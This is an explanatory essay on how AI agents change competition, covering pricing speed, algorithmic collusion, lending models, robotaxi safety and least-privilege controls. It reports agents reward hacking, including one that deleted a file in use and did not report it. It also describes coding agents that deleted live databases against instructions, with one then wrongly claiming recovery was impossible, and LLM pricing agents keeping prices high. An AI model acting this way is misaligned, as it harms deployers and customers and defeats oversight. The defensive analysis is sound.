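A retailer that can change prices faster than its rivals gains because it can respond to their prices before they can respond to its own. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

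The fastest retailers responded to the slower ones' price changes. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fast retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual. The fast retailers also had lower prices. Compared with the fastest, the daily retailer charged about 10% more for identical products and the weekly ones about 30% more.

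A small model shows how a difference in speed can produce such a gap and raise both prices. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply, and each shop's sales equal

1 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price.

If the rival charges r, a shop earns the most by charging 0.5 + 0.25r. When both shops set prices simultaneously, each price must be the best response to the other, so both charge 0.667.

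Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other responds almost at once. The slow shop knows that if it charges p, the fast shop will charge 0.5 + 0.25p. The slow shop's sales will therefore be

1 − p + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25p) = 1.25 − 0.875p.

Its profit, p × (1.25 − 0.875p), is highest at a price of 0.714. The fast shop's best answer to that is 0.679.

| | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
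| Each shop, if both set prices together | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Slow shop | 0.714 | 0.625 | 0.446 |
| Fast shop | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.460 |

Whenever the slow shop cuts its price, the fast shop will cut its own by a quarter as much, so the slow shop has less reason to compete on price. The slow shop therefore charges more, and the fast shop then raises its own price while staying cheaper. Both shops earn more and customers pay more, even though the shops have made no agreement.

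Unlike a slow trading firm, the slow shop has no reason to catch up. If it bought the same technology, both shops would return to a price of 0.667 and its own profit would fall slightly. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms may settle at different speeds, as the five retailers had. In this example, speed increases the fast shop's profit by less than 4%, and the shop would pay no more than that gain for the technology.

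The data fit this account but do not prove it. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs mostly did not explain the price gaps, but the retailers may also attract different customers. A fuller model fitted to the five retailers implied that differences in pricing technology had raised average prices by 5%, relative to a simulation of what the retailers would otherwise have charged.

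Speed can do more harm when a firm also commits its software to a lasting rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a single fast firm that chooses a rule that makes high prices most profitable for its rival. The fast firm can raise prices even if the rival considers only its current profit. In some cases, customers in the model end up worse off than if the two firms had openly formed a cartel.

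AI agents that shop for customers may give sellers another reason to be quick. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested such agents in a simulated market and found that they strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave the fastest sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In one setting, even GPT-4.1, which compared offers best of the models tested, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Newer models may do better, and *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, checks for this preference before it measures anything else. But as long as buying agents favour the first offer, a seller that waits for an employee to approve each quotation will lose orders to faster sellers, even if its offer is better.

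### When approval means leaving the market

The average race in London lasted 79 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, which is about 2,500 times as long. A firm that required a person to approve each order would never win a race. A market maker that required approval for each cancellation would do worse, because it would keep selling at stale prices until it widened its spread or left the market. The cost of review in the delegation rule, c, would then include the firm's whole profit from this kind of trading.

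People can still choose the strategy, set limits in advance and stop the agent later. But a supervisor who notices a fault can prevent only the orders the agent has not yet sent. An agent that responds in 29 microseconds could in principle act 34,000 times a second. Global Trading's *The need for speed*, a 2025 trade-press article, cites the example of Knight Capital, an established trading firm devastated by a single software glitch.

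An agent competing on speed may also act before it has read all the incoming data. Global Trading describes "speculative triggering", in which a firm's computer chip starts to send an order while price data are still arriving and abandons it if the remaining data weigh against the trade. The exchange Eurex permits this within limits and provides an address where firms can discard such messages. Mosaic Finance, a Paris market maker, accused Eurex of letting other firms flood the exchange with corrupted orders, which Eurex denies.

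Online shops face a different constraint, which is the number of price changes a person would have to approve. The fast retailers in Brown and MacKay's data took two or three days to respond to a rival, which left plenty of time to approve each change. But the fastest retailer made about 236 changes a day to its allergy medicines alone, while one of the weekly retailers made about six a week. Competition had made approval time-consuming but still possible. At a minute each, checking the fastest retailer's changes would take nearly four hours a day for one small category of products.

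An unwatched pricing rule can go wrong at any speed. Brown and MacKay recount how one seller on Amazon set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $50, that would take about 55 rounds. The sellers would have almost two months to notice if they updated prices once a day, but less than an hour if they updated every minute.

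*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that similar pressure will spread to bargaining. If agents negotiate for most buyers and sellers, each side may want more and faster rounds of offers to get the best deal. The paper calls this "high-frequency negotiation" and argues that firms will need to set limits beforehand, since people often will not be able to supervise it as it happens.

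### Making speed worth less

No trading firm can safely slow down alone, but an exchange can change its rules so that being slightly faster no longer wins trades. The proposal economists have studied most is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price.

In the earlier example, several firms would see that shares on offer at $20.00 were worth $20.03, and they would all have time to bid before the auction closed. Competition between them would push the price towards $20.03 and leave little profit for the winner. The market maker would usually have time to withdraw the offer anyway. A fast firm would have an advantage only if the news came just before the close. If its lead is 100 microseconds and an auction takes place every tenth of a second, that happens about one time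 in a thousand.

The evidence for batch auctions is mainly theory and calculation. The 17% saving is an estimate from a market without them, and it assumes that market makers would pass on their savings. Exchanges also have a reason to resist batch auctions. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), which reviews the research, notes that exchanges earn money by selling speed to traders.

Speed bumps have been used more in practice. IEX, a US exchange, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. IEX's software tracks prices on other exchanges and can reprice or cancel a stale quote while the fast firms' orders are still in the coil. Without this software, the delay would achieve little, because it applies to market makers and their rivals alike.

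IEX has used the system for shares since 2016 and proposed to extend it to options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. One change in a share price can leave hundreds or thousands of option quotes out of date. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the US regulator's approval. Its lawyer argued that the rule ["discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants"](), meaning the firms whose quotes IEX protects.

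Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported the argument in April, and the court rejected the challenge in May.

The ruling establishes that the speed bump is lawful, but not that it works. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the court deferred to the regulator's expertise and did not require more quantitative data. OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, reports that IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026 and that its stock exchange handles more than 4% of US share trading. Traders evidently find the system useful, but most trading still happens elsewhere.

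Better evidence comes from dark pools, which are private trading venues that don't display orders and often take their prices from public exchanges. Fast firms can trade there before the venue's price catches up. A study summarised in Markets Media's *Sharks in the dark* found that executing trades at random times protected the slower side from this practice.

Research partly supports the claim by defenders of fast trading that it makes markets cheaper for everyone. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading reduced costs, but they note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The benefits of automation therefore do not show that the latest increases in speed help investors.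 However, more speed is not always harmful. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model in which a faster exchange lets market makers update stale quotes sooner, and widens spreads only when news is frequent compared with ordinary trading.

Retail pricing would need different rules. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that competition law cannot deal with high prices that arise without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. In the two-shop example, a rule that made both shops set prices at the same time would return them to 0.667. Shops would also find it harder to respond to changes in cost or demand. The remedy may be simpler for AI shopping agents, because the firm or customer that deploys one can instruct it to collect offers until a deadline and then compare them.

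These changes to trading would give software more time, but none would give a person time to approve each order, since even a tenth of a second is too short. A firm whose safety check takes 50 microseconds would lose most races on a continuous exchange, but the delay would rarely matter in an auction held ten times a second. The auction would also reward the firm that offers the best price, so firms would compete less on their agents' speed and more on how accurately they estimate a share's value.

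## How the quality of the algorithm becomes a basis of competition

A more accurate algorithm makes fewer mistakes, which saves its owner money. In some markets it also leaves rivals with worse customers, even if their own algorithms stay the same. In lending, for example, people whom one lender refuses can apply to another.

### Two lenders and the same applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 100 of them would default. Two lenders use agents that accept everyone who would repay. Lender A's agent rejects 80% of those who would default and lender B's rejects 50%, and their mistakes are independent. Applicants whom both lenders accept split evenly between them.

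If B were the only lender, it would make 950 loans, 50 of them to defaulters, for a default rate of 5.3%. With A in the market, the 100 defaulters divide as follows.

| Decision on the defaulter | Number | Borrow from A | Borrow from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A accepts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only B accepts | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Both refuse | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each lender also gets 450 of the borrowers who repay. B now has 45 defaults in 495 loans, or 9.1%, while A has 15 in 465, or 3.2%. B's agent is as accurate as before, but B has lost half of its good borrowers and only a tenth of its bad ones.

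If a repaid loan earns $400 and a default costs $5,000, B would make $110,000 as the only lender but would lose $45,000 when competing with A, which would make $105,000. B cannot easily recover the loss by charging more, because borrowers with two offers would then choose A, leaving B, in this example, with only the 40 defaulters whom A had refused. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, since winning a customer may mean that rivals had good reason to refuse them.

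B might do better to rent A's model. Both lenders would then miss the same 20 defaulters and split them, for a default rate of 2.2% and a profit of $130,000 each. If B instead built an equally accurate model that made different mistakes, each lender would have a default rate of 3.8% and a profit of $90,000. Lenders can therefore gain from using the same model, but applicants may lose. Suppose each model also wrongly refuses 5% of the people who would repay. About 2 of the 900 good applicants would fail to get a loan anywhere if the models were independent, compared with 45 if the lenders shared one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms sharing a more accurate algorithm can make worse decisions overall than firms using less accurate independent ones.

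Studies of real lenders support parts of the example. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report an experiment in which a car-loan company randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to its human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned the company 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The evidence of harm to rivals is older and less direct. Sherrill Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1998) found that banks wrote off more loans in markets with more lenders, and that new banks had especially high losses. Those banks mostly relied on human judgement, but the mechanism is the same.

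### What rivals cannot rent

If every firm can rent the same general model, a lasting advantage has to come from something else, possibly private data. Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, examined about 250,000 purchases from a German furniture retailer that let customers pay later. They measured how often a score ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. A credit bureau's score, which any rival can buy, did so 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Simple data from the customer's visit, such as the type of device and the time of day, did so 69.6% of the time, and only the retailer has that data. Combining the two raised the figure to 73.6%.

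Using an agent creates more data. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that rents out an agent to email potential customers. The agent records which messages get replies and adjusts the next ones, so with more clients it has more replies to learn from. Lenders get less complete feedback, because they find out whether accepted applicants repay but never whether rejected applicants would have.

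Extra data also become less valuable as they accumulate. If a retailer checks 10,000 refunds and finds an error rate of 2%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Checking a million refunds would reduce that to 0.014 points, which would rarely change a decision. But the larger firm keeps its advantage when events are rare. Human drivers in the areas where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have a serious-injury crash about once every 4 million miles, so a rival with 1 million miles would probably have no such crash to study.

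Firms can also gain by better fitting the model to the job. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a market in which language-model agents bid for work. Agents instructed to assess their own skills, watch competitors and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of agents with the same underlying model and standard instructions. Rivals can copy instructions more easily than connections to a firm's records and routines. Building those connections took most of the effort in the hospital project that Kellogg and colleagues studied.

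A firm that can tolerate more errors can use a weaker agent or deploy an agent sooner. If lender B had cheaper funding and earned $600 on each repaid loan, it would make a $45,000 profit while competing with A, despite its 9.1% default rate. A shop can release an imperfect refund agent and learn from complaints. Waymo had to wait longer. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

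Once an agent has a lead, it can take much more of the market than a person could, because copies of it can do many jobs at once. In a simulation, Chiu and colleagues found that a single agent could dominate when all jobs required the same skill. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get equal amounts of work and approaches 1 if one gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, which allowed agents to specialise. These agents made random choices, so the inequality came from the market's rules, not their strategy.

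### Robotaxi safety

Robotaxis offer the best public evidence of an agent outperforming people at a dangerous job. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
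| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Dow (2026), in *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*, reports the same 82% reduction in injury crashes in September.

The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate because it assumes that people fail to report 32% of them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

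The figure for serious injuries is less precise. It corresponds to about 3 such crashes, against the 50 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true long-run average could be anywhere from about 1 to 9, which is still far below 50.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, supports the main finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed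 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own estimate.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any single percentage as the size of the benefit.

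CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) calls for comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of the same age that have modern driver assistance, since ordinary traffic includes many old cars. This is fair, because part of Waymo's safety advantage could come from its newer vehicles. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's injury and damage claims with those of people driving recent models.

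Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, whereas a bad human driver controls only one car.

Passengers cannot use these data to choose between companies. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and of the robotaxi companies, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former rival that withheld information about a serious crash from regulators, but could not calculate its crash rate. Without such rates, a safer company struggles to prove that it is safer, so competition rewards safety less.

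### Differences between language models

Buyers can now compare language-model agents by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan includes a test of this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies a check without properly doing the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

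The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so the brand is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. A deployer should therefore test its agent again whenever the vendor changes the model inside it.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data. A retailer cannot multiply these rates by its number of refunds, because the scenarios are not a sample of its work.

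Cheating is also hard to count. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cheating. The problem is worse for a firm that judges agents only by the number of cases they close, because an agent that closes refund cases without resolving them may look better than an honest one.

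The same model may behave very differently when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so at a rate of 94% after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. A deployer that connects several agents needs to test them together and keep rejected work out of the records they share.

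### Software that sets rents

When a robotaxi gets better at avoiding crashes, both Waymo and pedestrians benefit. But a pricing algorithm that gets better at raising profits may do so at customers' expense.

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment. Landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which the software used to calculate recommendations for competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords were sharing information they would normally keep from competitors and using it to align their rents.

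RealPage replied that landlords could reject its recommendations and that the software lowered rents when demand was weak. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, supports the second claim. It found that landlords who used such software raised rents more than other landlords in good times but cut them more in bad times. Those cuts fill apartments that would otherwise stand empty, which helps tenants as well as landlords.

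It is harder to tell whether the software also weakens competition. A landlord who raises the rent will lose some tenants to the building next door. Software that maximizes the two buildings' combined profit will recommend a higher rent than software that serves only that landlord, because tenants who move next door still pay rent to one of the two buildings. The two shops in the earlier pricing example each charge 0.667 and earn 0.444 when they compete. If one program set both prices to maximize their joint profit, each shop would charge 1 and earn 0.5.

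Calder-Wang and Kim tested which behaviour fitted the rents better and found that it was coordination. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in buildings using the software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month in December 2024. Both figures come from economic models, and the gap between them shows that the size of the effect is uncertain. Better pricing and weaker competition can also occur together, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

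In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department agreed on a settlement that bars RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when it calculates rents. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Landlords can still use software to respond to demand in their own buildings, so the settlement keeps most of the efficiency that RealPage claimed its software provided.

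### High prices without an agreement

Pricing algorithms may not need shared data to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let two simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given both firms' last prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the result. The programs were not instructed to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

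The researchers measured the outcome as

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit).

This is 0 under normal competition and 1 if the firms act like a single monopoly. The programs reached about 0.85. In the two-shop example, that would mean a price of about 0.87 instead of 0.667.

The programs kept prices high by punishing cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The example of the shops shows why this works. If both charge 1, a shop that drops to 0.75 raises its profit from 0.5 to 0.563 for one round. But if its rival then competes normally, both earn 0.444 per round, and two such rounds cost the shop more than it gained.

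Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which cast doubt on whether real firms would get the same result. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggested that they might. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The 2020 version of the study estimated that increase at 28%. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit a slow learning process. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the firms knew how the software worked.

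Language models can reach high prices much faster, since they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in their instructions affected how far above it the prices were. The researchers found concern about starting price wars in the agents' written plans.

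Competition between agents can also push prices down. In the job market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, with models including GPT-5, agents that could see the previous winning prices undercut each other, and pay kept falling. The agents also spent less time on training, so quality fell somewhat along with prices. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin which suggests that simple learning programs keep prices high because they explore too few alternatives, and that making them explore more brings prices down.

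### What the law prohibits

The main US law against price-fixing, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement between firms, and using the same software is not enough by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had not agreed with each other to use it, and the claim before the court did not depend on the software pooling their confidential information. The case against RealPage was stronger mainly because its software used competitors' private data.

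California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or terms. Firms may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressure another party to adopt its recommendations. Plaintiffs can also proceed without early evidence that the defendants did not decide independently, because such evidence is often only in the defendants' files. The law does not ban shared pricing software as such. A vendor may still comply if its customers are free to ignore its recommendations and there is no underlying agreement.

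New York has a stricter law for housing. Since December 2025, it has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates information from several landlords, even without proof of an explicit agreement between them.

These rules mostly target shared software and shared data. They do not clearly cover two retailers whose separate agents watch each other's public prices and learn that price cuts are unprofitable, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Banning high prices that arise this way would be difficult, because a competitive firm also has to watch and respond to its rivals. Regulators could more easily examine what a firm told its agent to do. In the experiments with GPT-4, a few words in the instructions were enough to change the price, and a deployer can keep a record of its instructions.

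## Limiting what an agent can reach and spend

A few words of instruction can change the prices an agent sets, but instructions cannot guarantee that it stays within a limit. Suppose the kitchen retailer instructs its refund agent never to pay more than $100. The model receives that instruction along with the policy, the order and the customer's message, and nearly always requests a refund within the limit. If it breaks the rule once in 10,000 cases and handles 10,000 cases a month, the retailer should expect about one oversized refund a month. A fraudster can get oversized refunds more often by rewording a message until one version works.

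Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its model produces. The retailer's payment software accepts a request only if it comes with a valid credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that proves what a program may do). If the agent's token covers refunds of up to $100, the software rejects a request for $800, even if a customer has persuaded the agent to make it. Without a credential for the payroll system, the agent cannot change anyone's pay unless it has another way in, whereas an instruction not to change pay would only make that unlikely.

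Other ways around a refund limit are easy to overlook. An agent that can edit the shop's settings can raise its own limit, and one that can issue gift cards can give away $800 without paying a refund. Permissions are also crude, because ordinary software can compare an amount with $100 but cannot determine whether a lid cracked in transit. The retailer still needs instructions for that.

Agents can misuse their access even when nobody is attacking them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The list does not show how often agents fail, and Cyera sells software for controlling them.

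### Six layers of limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Firms apply it in several layers, so that if a mistake gets through one layer, the next may still stop it.

The agent first needs its own account. If the retailer runs it under the refund manager's account, it can do everything the manager can, including approving large refunds, and the log will record its payments as the manager's. If the agent has a separate account, the retailer can give it fewer rights, trace its actions and suspend it without locking out an employee.

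An agent's credentials should be narrow and short-lived. A narrow, or "scoped", token might let the agent read recent orders and create refunds but not change addresses or delete records. If each token expires after an hour, someone who steals one at a random moment has on average half an hour to use it. Expiry does not help if the thief controls the agent itself, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It read all the settings stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. If those passwords had expired before anyone saw them, they would have been useless.

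Developers usually try out changes on a test copy of a system, or staging environment. The copy protects the live system only if the two don't share credentials. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. If the agent had held credentials only for the test system, it could have made the same mistake without touching live data.

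Spending caps limit the money an agent can lose. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident database, describes a service that lets agents trade cryptocurrency on customers' accounts. The service has no built-in loss limit, so customers must set their own limits on a subaccount. A customer who puts $1,000 in the subaccount can lose no more than that, as long as the agent cannot borrow or transfer in more money.

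A firm can require a second confirmation for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. The confirmation has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, because an agent asked "Are you sure?" can answer yes. Sending the request to an employee's phone is safer, as long as such requests are rare enough that the employee still reads them. The firm can also delay deletions by a day or two so that someone can cancel a mistaken one.

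The last safeguard is a backup that the agent cannot reach, kept under another account with different credentials. A firm that copies its database every six hours loses at most six hours of records if the copies work, but they may not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of television, and the backups then failed.

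### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It rents its servers from Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the events the next day.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its credentials did not match those the system expected.
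2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", the storage space in which Railway keeps a customer's data.
3. It needed a token to do this, so it searched the available files and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway's system accepted the request without asking for confirmation, because the token carried authority over everything in the account, including live systems.
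5. The volume contained the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have rejected the request whatever the agent was trying to do. PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. A deployer can check what a token allows by trying it on a disposable project before leaving it anywhere an agent can read.

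Some of the other layers would have helped too. A confirmation sent to an employee would probably have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup with another provider would have shortened the outage. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but it did not protect the live data because the token worked outside it. A spending cap would have made no difference, since deleting a database costs nothing.

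When PocketOS asked the agent to explain itself, the agent listed safety rules it said it had broken, including rules against destructive actions. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. But if the list is accurate, the agent's token allowed the deletion even though its instructions prohibited it.

Railway later recovered the data. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway also added a delay to deletions. The delay protects Railway's other customers too, including those who have never checked their tokens.

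### Replit and Binance

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides both the coding agent and the servers. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

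Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit had given the agent access to the live database while the agent was still developing the application, and the company's main remedy was to separate test and live databases automatically. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss code but not change it. Lemkin had banned changes only by instructing the agent, whereas this mode would enforce the ban by restricting the agent's permissions. Unlike PocketOS's nearby backups, Replit's survived, and Lemkin got the data back.

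The October 2026 theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance began with attackers, not an agent's mistake. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June, the attackers got an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets to download tampered software. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who else was on the team. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and got malicious code onto that engineer's computer.

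On 20 October they used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer, with credentials stolen from the other, to start the withdrawals.

The attackers do not seem to have needed the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Binance's *Security Incident Update* states that the company had found no evidence of a key leak. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the attackers made the first transfers through Binance's own signing service, which authorises transactions. As at PocketOS, a system carried out a harmful request because it came with valid authority.

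The AI tool's contribution is hard to judge. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, called it the only new element and said that no other step required a model. Segal also listed ordinary failures, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents make theft easier, but it does show that a firm should plan for someone else taking over its AI tools. An attacker who takes over a user's computer gains little extra from a tool that can use only that user's rights, but also gains any broader rights the tool has of its own.

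Binance also lacked a quick way to cancel credentials. It had to devise procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack, Greig reports, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. An hourly cap on withdrawals could have reduced the loss, but only if the attackers could not change it. Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and retired the compromised credentials.

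### What governments recommend

One week after the PocketOS deletion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies call strict adherence to least privilege critical because an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. They warn that poorly managed privileges can let attackers take over an agent's access or impersonate a trusted agent, and can lead to "scope creep", in which an agent's access gradually grows beyond its task.

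IMDA launched Singapore's framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The first part includes limits on an agent's tools and data. IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and that people not give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

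That last rule prevents an employee who may approve refunds of up to $500 from setting up an agent that approves $5,000. It would not have helped PocketOS if the person who created the token was authorized to delete the database. Least privilege is stricter because it limits an agent's access to what its task requires, even if its user has more authority.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Each firm also has to turn the framework's general advice into numbers that suit its own business.

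### A budget for refunds

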